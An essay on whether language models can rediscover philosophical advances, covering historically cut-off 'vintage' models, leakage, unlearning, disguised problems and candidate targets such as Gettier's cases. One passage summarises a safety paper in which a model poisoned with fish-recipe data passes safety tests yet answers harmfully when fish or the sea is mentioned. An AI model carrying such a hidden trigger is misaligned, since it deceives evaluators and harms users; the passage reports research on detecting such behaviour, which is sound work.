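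A similar delay could spoil a philosophical test. Most writing about a debate appears after the debate has started, so a model with a 1962 cutoff would have been trained on far more text about the philosophy of 1940 than about that of 1960. Talkie's answers can also reflect a period decades before its nominal date. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), by a historian who tested talkie before its release, describes asking 100 copies of the model what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, and one reply to a similar question named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. The historian thinks that the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s, but that the Victorian etiquette books used in post-training made it converse as if it were several decades earlier. If such a model misses an advance, the reason may be that it is answering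 from the wrong period.

Liu's tests on the model also miss all the known contamination in the second collection. Liu searched that collection for signs of late writing that the cleaning rules had not used, and found prefaces from the 1840s, notes from 1914 and 1921, and at least four books that were probably written too late. Those four books make up 0.05% of the text. One test had exposed the first model, whose training texts were badly dated, because it asked for one specific piece of later knowledge. Given a list of Qing emperors' reign names that ended with the one current in 1840, the first model ranked the opening character of the following reign's name as the most likely next character. The rebuilt model ranked it 203rd.

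### Ignorance of events and ignorance of ideas

Testers can detect leaked events because nobody could work them out in advance. If a model with a 1913 cutoff can give the name and year of the Civil Rights Act, it must have read about the Act. But a model might work out a philosophical idea by itself. If a model with a 1962 cutoff says that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, it may have read about Gettier's cases, or it may have made the discovery the tester was hoping for. No quiz on the idea can distinguish the two, because any answer that suggests a leak would also count as a rediscovery.

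Filters have trouble with ideas for a related reason. They look for telltale words, such as the names of later presidents. Gettier's cases involve two men applying for a job, ten coins in a pocket and a man who may own a Ford, and a reader in 1913 would have known nearly every word. Searching for "Gettier" finds only the texts that name him. (The idea may also have been in print before the cutoff, in which case correct dates don't help.)

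Even with a very low rate of leakage, the training text can still include the idea being tested. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of talkie's training text is from after 1930. Such text would be fifty times rarer than the four late books in Liu's collection, which Liu's tests can't detect. But 260 billion tokens would then include 2.6 million later ones, the length of 2,000 three-page philosophy papers like Gettier's, which has about 1,300 tokens. Most of the leaked text would probably be government reports and editors' prefaces. However, a few paragraphs on the right subject might be enough to reveal the idea, and a tester can't tell from the overall leakage rate whether they are there.

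Still, a leak as small as one footnote might have no effect, because a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before it can recall it. A tester could measure this by training a second copy of the model with, say, ten passages about Gettier added to its training data. If the second copy does no better on the test than the first, a leak of that size doesn't matter. If it does much better, the tester has to search the original data for passages of that kind. Liu's comparison of two collections is a large-scale version of this experiment. A larger model may well learn more from the same passage, so the copies would have to be as large as the model in the real test, which would roughly double the cost of training.

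Incidental details can also reveal a leak. One of Gettier's cases includes the guess that a friend is in Barcelona. A model that reached the same conclusion by reasoning would have no reason to choose that city, so if Barcelona appeared in its answer, the tester should suspect a leak. The absence of such details would be only weak evidence against a leak, because the model might have read a paraphrase.

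The tester can search the training data directly only if the developers share it. Luo and colleagues have released theirs. At the end of May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, where developers publish models and data, listed three models and no training data.

### The price of ignorance

Each precaution against leakage tends to weaken the model. Strict date filters throw away text. Liu, for example, left out 825 books because nobody could tell when they were written. Avoiding modern transcription leaves the text full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Careful post-training can also leave a model worse at following instructions. The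 version of TypewriterLM post-trained on only about a thousand examples did significantly worse at this than talkie, though talkie is also larger.

The hardest limit is the scarcity of historical text. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, a Polish article on TypewriterLM's cutoff and similar models, notes that developers still lack enough ready-to-use text to build very large historical models. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. This would be roughly four times what talkie had, but only about a fiftieth of the 50 trillion words Evans thinks a strong model might need.

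Current vintage models are far weaker than that. Luo and colleagues tested models on choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They measured 50% for talkie and 49% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of talkie's parameters. TypewriterLM scored 36%, where guessing would give 25%. Part of the gap comes from the language of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of them in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40% and a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. A philosophical prompt should therefore use the language of the period.

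The best evidence of how much a vintage model can do with a truly new idea comes from an experiment in which Levine and colleagues gave such models a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new programs. The models solved some problems when allowed 100 attempts at each, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. That takes some grasp of what it means to reverse a procedure, but is far from inventing Gettier's cases.

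Copyright makes philosophy harder to test than early physics. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as their cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States, and this date moves forward by one year each January. American text from before 1963 will not all be out of copyright until 2058, although some already is because nobody renewed the copyright. Many of the philosophical advances a tester might choose date from between 1950 and 2010. To test for these, a developer would have to license the earlier text that is still in copyright or be prepared to defend training on it without permission.

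Most existing models have cutoffs outside this period. Luo and colleagues mention one family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens, and another with cutoffs up to 1963. The models in the second family have only 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth of talkie's. Researchers in finance have trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. A test based on Nozick's experience machine needs a cutoff of 1973, which none of these models has.

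Evans is more hopeful in *Vintage Large Language Models*, arguing that much of the best text from 1900, 1950 or 1990 survives and that the missing text is mostly casual writing like that on social media. This may be true of philosophy, since the main books and journals of the 1950s are in libraries. But those can teach a model only what philosophers had argued. A language model gets its general competence from a much larger body of ordinary text, so losing the casual writing may do more harm than Evans suggests.

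### Would Evans's remedies work?

Evans proposes to address the scarcity of old text by having a weaker vintage model paraphrase it for a stronger one. Luo and colleagues have already used a small version of this idea, with TypewriterLM writing most of the questions in its own post-training data. Paraphrase can help a model learn more from each document, but it can't add facts or arguments that the original lacked, and it may lose some. A weak model that can't follow an argument about knowledge will probably blur the distinctions the argument depends on, and a stronger model trained on the paraphrase would learn the blurred version. The stronger model would also learn any later ideas that the weak model had picked up, in wording that a search for the original passage wouldn't find.

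To reduce cost, Evans proposes training in chronological order with forks. A developer would train one model on everything up to a certain year and copy it, then keep training one copy on the same text and the other on text from later years. A philosopher could use this method to make a series of models with cutoffs just before 1963, 1974 and other useful dates, all sharing most of their training. Each later model could also be compared with the one before it, because it has the same background but has been trained on text that includes the advance. Evans warns that the models might be slightly worse than ones trained in the ordinary way.

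Forking doesn't create more old text, and it makes dating errors more harmful. With a single cutoff at the end of 1962, filing a 1955 paper under 1935 does no harm. In a series that includes a 1940 cutoff, the same error contaminates the 1940 model and every test that uses it. A later footnote left in the shared early text is worse, because every copy inherits it, and a developer who found it would have to retrain the whole series from that point.

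## Can models that have already read the answer be tested?

Vintage models are all far less capable than current models, so many researchers use a strong model that has read almost everything and try to stop its reading from helping. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, but it is harder to do in philosophy than in science, as some informal polls of language models show.

### Seven models, one answer

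In early 2026 a blogger put two famous puzzles, Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, to seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box or that box plus $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000. In Sleeping Beauty, a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, never remembers an earlier waking, and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. All seven models took only the closed box, which philosophers call one-boxing, and put the chance of heads at 1/3. Every model in a similar poll in June 2025 also one-boxed.

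Human experts are much less united. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the largest group, about 39%, took both boxes. Specialists in decision theory favour two boxes more than other philosophers do. So the models were not just repeating the most common view among philosophers.

The models may have been repeating somebody else's answer. Readers of the 2025 poll noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name common on web forums where nearly everyone one-boxes and much rarer in academic philosophy. However, none of the models in that poll mentioned the newer decision theories popular on the same forums, though two models did when other people repeated the question.

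The blogger suggested several other explanations. Human raters may have preferred one-boxing during post-training because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative. One-boxing may also be easier to reach by reasoning in ordinary language, since it is the choice that tends to make people rich. Or training that makes models more capable may push them towards these answers, and the answers may be correct. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models one-box more often, but better reasoning and better memory would explain this equally well. One reader added that anyone with a copy of a language model can predict what it will do, so a model has unusually good grounds for believing in the predictor.

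The polls don't show which of these explanations is right. The seven models don't provide independent evidence, because their developers train them on much the same web text. The blogger also asked each question only a few times, and the request for "personal" answers may have influenced the replies.

This is less of a problem in mathematics. A proof recited from memory is still valid, and a tester who suspects recitation can set a new problem and check the answer. A philosophical question often has only two or three possible answers, and a model has read the arguments for each, along with the standard objections and replies. It can therefore recite the reasoning as well as the answer. New problems are also scarce, since philosophers have spent decades on a fairly small set of cases.

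Arguing with the model doesn't help much either. The blogger could sometimes persuade Claude to accept a version of the answer 1/2, with 55% confidence, by showing it a series of posts defending that answer and taking it through the argument. Claude may have changed its mind because it met a better argument, as a good reasoner would, but a mimic would also change its answer when given different text.

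### Telling the model to pretend

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that the year is 1962 and ask it to answer accordingly. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested a version of this for historical research in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then used a second model, which they had trained to estimate when a text was written, to date the continuations.

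The dating model placed most of the real passages in the early twentieth century and most of GPT-4o's in the twenty-first. Underwood and colleagues compared the two sets of guesses with a measure that is 0 when they are distributed identically. GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one example of period prose and 0.35 with twenty, so extra examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

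Further training on period text worked much better. A smaller version of GPT-4o, trained on about two thousand passages, scored 0.002, so the dating model could hardly distinguish its writing from real period text. For a test with human experts, Underwood and colleagues trained other copies of the same small model. They chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently, and wrote a question for each passage to answer. One such subject was the disease beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Each copy was trained on about 200 of these pairs and then answered the remaining questions. For each question, experts saw the period passage alongside three model answers and had to pick out the real passage. They picked it 56% of the time, the trained copy's answer 30% of the time, and ordinary GPT-4o's 10% of the time.

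These experiments are about style and attitude, and newer models may be better mimics, but better mimicry wouldn't make a rediscovery test valid. In some of the conditions, as many as 20% of the replies contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that *x*", which a model can write only if it already has *x*. The same problem arises with Gettier when a model plays a philosopher of 1962. It may be reproducing a counterexample to the justified-true-belief account from its training data, or defending the account only to stay in character. Neither response shows the tester what the model would have done without that knowledge.

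### Disguising the problem

A tester can also try to keep the model from recognizing the problem. In a short description of AInstein, Mishra and colleagues propose turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms. Their full paper reports results on a less ambitious set, 1,214 papers accepted at a 2025 AI conference.

One model reads the summary of a paper and writes down the problem the paper addressed, leaving out the solution. Two critic models can each send the draft back up to 20 times. A fresh copy of a model then receives only the problem and proposes a solution, which goes through the same rounds of criticism. Finally, a judging model scores the solution from 1 to 5 and compares it with the one in the paper.

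The best solver was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to the judge, it solved 74% of the problems. It rediscovered the paper's method 84% of the time if a near match counted, but 19% of the time if the two methods had to be functionally equivalent. Reporting only the lenient figure would give a very different impression of the same answers.

The evidence that models find valid new methods is weak. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models are better at this than at rediscovering the original methods, because the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated 59% of the solutions both valid and different from the paper's. But GPT-OSS-120B had also written the best solutions, and when Qwen3-235B judged the solutions instead, that figure fell to 15%, while the strict rediscovery rate barely changed.

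A bigger concern is that the disguised problem statement can give away part of the answer. One of the statements that Mishra and colleagues print is about reconstructing three-dimensional surfaces from images without assuming that every part of a scene has the same kind of geometry. It keeps the technical terms and adds that the solution must adapt its assumptions to the local surface and support unbiased sampling, which already outlines an answer. Both models whose replies appear in the paper proposed a way to adapt the assumptions and a way to choose the samples. BACON's programmers similarly gave away part of the discovery by supplying only the two relevant columns of data.

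The overall figures support the same conclusion. GPT-OSS-120B's strict rediscovery rate was 15% on problems written by Qwen, 17% on those written by a third model, Mistral, and 19% on those GPT-OSS-120B wrote itself. The three writers rank in the same order on the judge's ratings of how much of the solution leaked into the problem statements. Three data points are weak evidence, but this is the pattern one would expect if the leaks were helping.

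*NewtonBench* (2025) describes a stronger disguise, which makes the memorised answer wrong. The researchers alter known physical laws and ask a model to find the altered law by experimenting on a simulated system. They tested 11 models and found a "clear but fragile" ability to do this. It declined steeply as the systems became more complex and was very sensitive to measurement noise.

The blogger who polled the seven models altered Newcomb's problem in a similar way, cutting the $1 million prize to $1,001. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that you treat your own choice as evidence of what it predicted. In the original problem, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 on average and taking both boxes about $11,000. With the smaller prize, one-boxing is worth about $991 and taking both boxes about $1,010, so the same calculation now favours taking both.

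DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated the same averages as DeepSeek but stayed with one box. This looks like attachment to a familiar answer, but it may not have been, because the question did not specify the predictor's accuracy, and above about 99.95% one-boxing has the higher average payoff even with the smaller prize. The change also tests only one way of reasoning about the problem, since someone who takes both boxes because the money is already there or not has no reason to change her answer when the prize shrinks. Altering a thought experiment may start a new argument about the right verdict, whereas a physicist who alters a law knows exactly what the new answer is.

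### Deleting the answer

Yang proposes deleting a result from a model before asking the model to derive it. The tester first lists everything that would give the result away, which Yang calls its "forget-closure", and then trains the model further to make it worse at producing any of this material. After checking that the knowledge is gone, the tester gives the model some permitted starting points for the derivation.

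Yang reports no experiment but suggests some pilots in which a computer can check the answer. In one, the tester deletes the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which quickly finds a word in a long text without going back over letters it has already compared. The model then has to design an efficient search method, and hidden test cases show whether it works.

Current deletion methods often stop a model from stating an idea without removing the idea itself. Yang distinguishes removal from suppression, in which the idea seems to be gone but the right prompt will still produce it. In work Yang reviews, other researchers found that models can often reconstruct a deleted fact from related ones, and that a little retraining can restore what seemed lost. Yang would therefore test for paraphrases and indirect routes to the idea, look for traces of it in the network's internal activity, and check whether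 a little retraining brings it back.

These checks have a drawback when the aim is rediscovery. When someone is deleting private data, the deletion has failed if the model can reconstruct a deleted fact from other knowledge. In a rediscovery test, the model is supposed to reconstruct the target that way. If the tester treats every reconstruction as a leak and keeps deleting until there are no more, the deletions will make the model fail, but if the tester stops earlier, a success may come from leftover memory. Yang wants to delete the intermediate results that lead to the target but keep the axioms, although the axioms also lead to the target by a longer route. The difficulty of the test depends on which knowledge the tester deletes and which the tester keeps.

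Mathematicians can at least trace which theorems a proof relies on and choose a sensible place to stop deleting. It is far less clear what a tester would have to delete for Gettier. Removing his name and his two cases would not be nearly enough, because much later writing contains the same idea without either. In one example, a driver looks at the one real barn in a district full of convincing fakes and correctly believes that she is looking at a barn. Philosophers have also built most theories of knowledge since 1963 to deal with cases like these, so the tester would have to delete those theories too, and with them much of modern epistemology. Underwood and colleagues doubt for a similar reason that machine forgetting would be any easier than training a model from scratch on old text, since a historian needs the model to lose a whole social context rather than a single fact.

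Deleting that much could also damage the ability under test. Yang suggests checking that the model still does well on unrelated benchmarks, but a general knowledge test might not show whether it had become worse at inventing counterexamples. A tester could check this directly by asking for counterexamples to definitions of other concepts, such as lying or promising, before and after the deletion.

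### Using targets newer than the model

Testers don't have to hide or delete a target that appeared after the developers finished collecting training data. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) used publication dates to look for the effect of memory. Models worked through the research behind 30 neuroscience papers, proposing the next question or experiment, receiving the result and then drawing conclusions. Four of the five models, all except DeepSeek-R1, did worse on papers published after their training cutoff than on earlier ones. Cui takes this as a sign that some of their apparent competence is memory. The later papers may also have been harder, and Cui acknowledges that developers' reported cutoffs are not always precise.

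A 2026 experiment applied the same idea to four recent AI safety papers to test research judgment. The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.8 divide each paper into its main finding and the claims that followed from further experiments. They then showed seven models only the main finding and asked them to propose the missing experiments, allowing up to 64 proposals per attempt and four attempts at each setting. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the proposals. A proposal counted as a match if it changed the same thing as one of the hidden experiments and measured something comparable, even if it predicted the opposite outcome.

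The result depended heavily on the paper. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all 8 hidden claims of one paper, 10 of 12 and 7 of 9 for two others, and 2 of 7 for the last. The share of claims recovered varied about 1.4 times as much between papers as between models. The newer and larger models did not clearly do better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the more powerful Claude Fable 5 on every paper. The result of a philosophical test with a single target might likewise depend more on the target than on the model.

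In the hardest paper, the researchers trained a model on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous recipes for fish. The model behaved well in ordinary safety tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The two claims that the tested models recovered were natural next steps, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. The other five concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers instruct a model to behave badly while training it on bad behaviour, so that it doesn't learn to behave that way unasked. None of the tested models connected the experiment to this technique. When the experimenters revealed one of these five claims, the models occasionally found the most similar of the others, but in 35 attempts none found the two least similar.

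This could be a failure of imagination, but the prompt may also have discouraged such distant ideas, since its instructions were to stay close to the paper's own models, data and methods. Many of the models' other proposals were sensible too. One was to poison every recipe except the fish, to see whether the effect depended on fish in particular. This experiment was not in the paper, so the proposal received no credit. The number of claims to find also depended on which model had divided up the paper. When GPT-5.5 divided up some of the same papers, it listed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims.

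### Checking what a model remembers

Because cutoff dates are unreliable, the experimenters also showed each model the shortened papers and asked whether it recognised them and could recall the missing experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they recognised one of the papers, so the experimenters left both models out of the combined score for that paper.

A reader objected that Haiku 4.5 could not have remembered the paper, because the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. It was also odd that two of the weaker models remembered a paper that the strongest did not. The experimenters admitted that they had reported the wrong cutoff dates, and thought that the two models had probably made up their recollections.

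As another check, they asked each model to guess the surnames of a paper's authors from its title. For the disputed paper, no model got any of the six names right. For another paper, three models named four of the five authors, probably because the same team had written a well-known earlier paper on a similar subject. Most of the remaining correct guesses were common surnames, such as Li and Wang.

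The reader suggested a better method, in which the tester gives the model a paper's title and authors and asks for as much detail as it can recall. The tester then asks the same of a model that is certainly too old to have read the paper, to see how much a model can guess. Both sides thought memory had not affected the main results. But the first check had found memories that did not exist, and with the reader's method a tester could mistake a model's knowledge of a research group for knowledge of its latest paper.

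A tester could run the experiment on a new philosophy paper by hiding its central objection and asking a model to supply one. If the model came up with the same objection, that would show it can predict what a philosopher would say next, but specialists might still decide in a few years that the objection fails. The best test cases are recent results that come with a proof, such as a theorem that several plausible principles can't all be true, because a competent reader can check the proof right away.

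## Which philosophical advances are settled enough to use?

A tester can't use a philosophical advance as an answer key unless specialists agree that it was an advance, and philosophers agree on very little. But nearly all of them accept some theorems and counterexamples, and they agree that certain problems exist even when they disagree about the solution. Most usable targets will therefore be theorems, counterexamples, or discoveries of problems.

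A target must meet four other requirements. It needs a clear date, because the cutoff has to fall before it. People at the cutoff must have been able to ask the question it answers, or the prompt will have to introduce a later idea. A thinker must be able to reach the answer by reasoning, without an observation that nobody had yet made. And a grader must be able to recognise the answer in unfamiliar words. Gettier's paper has problems with agreement, its date and whether people could have asked the question, although it seems at first to meet all of these requirements.

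### How much do philosophers agree on?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers grants that philosophers make progress but denies that there has been "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body and whether people have free will. By "large" he means as large as in mathematics and the natural sciences over the same period.

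David Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems for his field, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it and have come close on almost none.

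Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report more evidence of disagreement from the 2020 survey that asked about Newcomb's problem, which 1,785 philosophers completed (23% of those invited). None of the 40 main questions had an answer that 80% accepted or leaned towards. The closest, at 79.5%, was the view that there is an external world and we can know about it. Only 52% favoured physicalism about the mind. The survey probably understates agreement, because there is little point in asking questions that philosophers regard as closed. When asked about progress in philosophy, 42% said there has been a lot, 47% a little and 4% none.

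Stoljar is more optimistic in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, arguing that philosophers have solved some famous problems and that people miss this because they don't look at how the problems were first stated. One of his examples is David Hume's argument that it is irrational to infer from observed emeralds all being green that all emeralds are green. Hume's argument assumes that a rational inference must be deductive, so that the premise guarantees the conclusion. Almost all philosophers now reject this assumption, since a premise can also support a conclusion by making it probable enough. They still argue about induction, but Stoljar says these arguments are about later problems on the same topic.

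Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence and so overlooks controversies about the mind that have hardly changed since the seventeenth century. Both could be right, since philosophers can give up a particular argument while the wider dispute continues.

A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even Chalmers accepts that philosophers have converged on many smaller claims, and a test needs only a few. Stoljar's examples would still make poor targets. Philosophers didn't drop Hume's assumption in any particular year. Descartes's argument that the mind is not physical relied on the idea that matter is nothing but extension in space. Scientists as well as philosophers abandoned that idea, so a model might not be able to reject it by reasoning alone. But Stoljar's attention to exact wording is useful, because a test could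 target the question "Must a rational inference be deductive?" but not "the problem of induction".

*Are Philosophers Absurd? (2026)* describes a persistent scepticism about relying on expert testimony to settle philosophical questions. A tester who treats specialists' agreement as an answer key relies on such testimony. Advances whose supporting arguments are short enough for the tester to check are therefore safer targets, and they tend to be refutations.

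### Why refutations win more agreement than theories

Chalmers thinks that philosophical arguments seldom compel agreement because opponents can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much. Suppose a critic of utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, objects that it would require a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five. A utilitarian can reply that people will be better off if surgeons never consider such things. The critic then has to attack a more careful version of the theory. Chalmers says this process produces more sophisticated disagreement over time.

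Refuting a general claim is easier than establishing one, because a single counterexample is enough. If everyone accepts the judgment about that case, the claim's defenders have few premises left to deny. Agreement is even firmer when the refutation is a proof. Chalmers mentions David Lewis's 1976 proof against the attractive idea that the probability of "if A, then B" is always the probability of B given A.

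A fair die is enough to show how it works. Let A be "the die landed on an even number" and B be "it landed on six". The probability of six given an even number is 1/3, so on the proposed view "if it landed even, it landed on six" also has a probability of 1/3. Now suppose that you learn it landed on six. The probability of six given even is then 1, so the conditional has a probability of 1. If you learn instead that it didn't land on six, the conditional has a probability of 0. Before you learn either, its probability must be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely you are to learn each:

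1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6

So the same sentence has a probability of both 1/3 and 1/6, which is impossible. A defender can avoid the contradiction by denying that the view applies after you learn something new, but the view then loses much of its appeal. This result would be a good target for a model with a cutoff at the end of 1975. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed the view in print in 1970, so people could already ask whether it was true, and a tester could state it in a sentence.

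A theorem like Lewis's is settled in the sense that its result follows from its assumptions. A counterexample is settled when nearly everyone shares the judgment about the case. For a newly noticed problem to count as settled, specialists need only agree that it is real.

A distinction is harder to use. In the 1940s Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Philosophers still use his terms but dispute whether knowing how is a form of knowing that. The date is also uncertain, because *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) cites recent work suggesting that Ryle took the distinction from Margaret MacDonald, who published on the subject in 1937. A model could also draw the distinction in passing, among many useless ones, without identifying it as important.

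The worst targets are theories that most specialists merely favour. In the 2020 survey, 59% of philosophers favoured compatibilism, the view that we can act freely even if earlier events determine everything we do. A tester who made compatibilism the right answer would reward models for agreeing with a modest majority.

### What Gettier refuted

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that a person can have a justified true belief and still lack knowledge. His argument assumes both that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces another from it, is justified in believing that too.

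In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true, and on Gettier's two assumptions it is justified. But it isn't knowledge, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket when it is true because of the coins in his own.

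Even this refutation has less support than one might expect. When Bourget and Chalmers asked about the analysis of knowledge, 24% of about a thousand respondents accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32% favoured a different analysis, and 31% thought that knowledge has no analysis. Most of these respondents were not specialists in the theory of knowledge, which only 407 people in the whole survey named as a specialism, and some may have meant justified true belief with an extra condition. But a few philosophers defend the old definition against the cases. The safest target is therefore the case itself rather than the verdict on the definition. Someone who insists that Smith knows can still agree that his belief meets the three conditions, and that the definition fails if he doesn't know.

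The date is a bigger problem. In 1948 Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Russell used the case to show that true belief isn't enough for knowledge, but didn't point out that the man also seems justified in trusting the clock. In the eighth century the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and, on arriving, finds water hidden under a rock.

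Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* contains a precursor to Gettier's cases that talkie could have read. Russell imagined a man who believes that the late prime minister's surname began with B because he thinks it was Balfour. The late prime minister was really Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, whom Russell counted under B, so the belief is true but isn't knowledge. Russell didn't say whether the man had good grounds for thinking it was Balfour. If he had read it in a reliable newspaper, this would be a Gettier case, because he would have deduced a true belief from a justified but false one. So a model with a 1930 cutoff could produce a good counterexample by adding one detail to Russell's example.

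### A younger definition than philosophers supposed

Verhaegh argues that the definition of knowledge Gettier is credited with overturning was a recent fashion, although philosophers often trace it back to Plato. He examined nine English-language textbooks on the theory of knowledge from 1899 to 1959, and found that the earlier ones rarely tried to define knowledge. Before the Second World War, most writers on the subject thought that knowledge was not a kind of belief. They treated knowing as an act in which the mind directly grasps its object, and thought that believing falls short of this. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson wrote that a man who knows something "does not believe at all what he knows". As late as 1949, A. D. Woozley called the strict separation of the two the traditional view, although he rejected it.

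The definition that Gettier attacked became common only after the war. In a 1947 lecture, A. J. Ayer analysed knowledge as true belief supported by good evidence. By 1952, Ryle was describing "quite a vogue" for saying that to know is to believe something true and have reasons for it. Gettier's method of using imagined cases was also new. In 1952, Norman Malcolm published a series of such cases about whether a gorge would be dry, and asked in each whether we would say that the speaker knew. Gettier studied at Cornell, where Malcolm taught, and named Malcolm as the dominant influence on his development. Gettier's footnote about Plato also seems to follow scholarship of the 1950s, since earlier scholars had usually read Plato as separating knowledge from belief.

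This history makes a pre-1931 cutoff a poor choice for a Gettier test. A model trained on that period's philosophy might well give the expected answer, that a justified true belief is not always knowledge, but explain it by saying that knowing is a different state of mind from believing, which has nothing to do with luck. Telling the model to assume that knowledge is a kind of belief would introduce an idea that Russell held but few other philosophers of the time did.

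A 1962 cutoff avoids that difficulty but makes the test easier. By then the definition was in print, along with Malcolm's way of testing definitions and Russell's stopped clock example. Gettier's contribution was to combine the method and the example and use them against the definition. An easier test suits today's vintage models, which are so weak that they would probably fail a harder one, and the tester would learn little from that failure.

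### Other candidates

There is a stronger case that philosophers agree on several other advances. A model could in principle reach all of them by reasoning, so the table below compares them on the other requirements.

| Candidate | What specialists agree on | First in print | Could people ask the question beforehand? | What counts as success | Could a pre-1931 model face it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
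| Gödel's incompleteness theorems | The proofs | 1930 (abstract), 1931 (paper) | Yes | A valid proof | Yes, if it hasn't read the abstract |
| Turing's analysis of computation | The proof and, nearly always, the definition | 1936 | Yes | An equivalent definition | Yes |
| Arrow's theorem | The proof | 1950 (article), 1951 (book) | Partly | A proof from similar conditions | Yes, with more groundwork to do |
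| The non-identity problem | That the problem exists | 1976 | Indirectly | A case in which a choice changes who is born | Yes |
| Gettier's counterexamples | That the cases meet the three conditions | 1963 | From about 1947 | A new case with the same structure | Only with the definition supplied |

Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove or disprove every arithmetical statement. His second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Hilbert had hoped for proofs of completeness and consistency, so the question was well known. Gödel announced the first theorem in September 1930 and published an abstract that October, so a cutoff at the end of 1930 is slightly too late. The abstract is probably not in talkie's training text, because it is in German and the training text is in English.

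The theorems' philosophical implications are less certain than their proofs. Chalmers cites their effect on formalism, the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by rules, as a rare case in which a formal result almost settled a philosophical question. But modified versions of formalism still have serious defenders, and 6% of respondents to a question about the foundations of mathematics in the 2020 survey favoured formalism.

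Alan Turing's paper is unusual because it contains a positive analysis that nearly all specialists accept. He asked what a human clerk does when calculating by fixed rules. The clerk looks at a few symbols at a time, writes or erases one, and moves on, and is always in one of a limited number of states of mind. Turing described an imaginary machine that works this way, and proved that no such machine can decide, for every formula of logic, whether the formula is provable. Nobody can prove that the machine covers everything we mean by calculating by rule. But in the same year Alonzo Church and Emil Post reached definitions that were independent of Turing's or looked very different from it, and all three cover exactly the same calculations.

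Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about turning individual preferences into a group ranking. Majority voting can fail at this with only three voters and three options. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it must rank one option above another if everyone does, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and it must not simply copy one person's ranking. A model with a 1930 cutoff would have to choose such conditions without the economics of the following two decades.

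These three theorems are the most firmly agreed on, but they are also the closest to mathematics, where testers can already check a model's proofs. A model that rediscovered Gödel's theorems might be showing little more than mathematical talent. Turing's description of the clerk and Arrow's choice of conditions are more philosophical, so a tester interested in philosophy should not supply them in the prompt.

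The non-identity problem has no proof. Derek Parfit, who did most to make it famous, asked what is wrong with a choice that leads to a worse life for a future person who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a woman knows that a child she conceives now will have a painful condition but still have a life worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, the child she has can't complain that her choice made them worse off, because waiting would have produced a different child.

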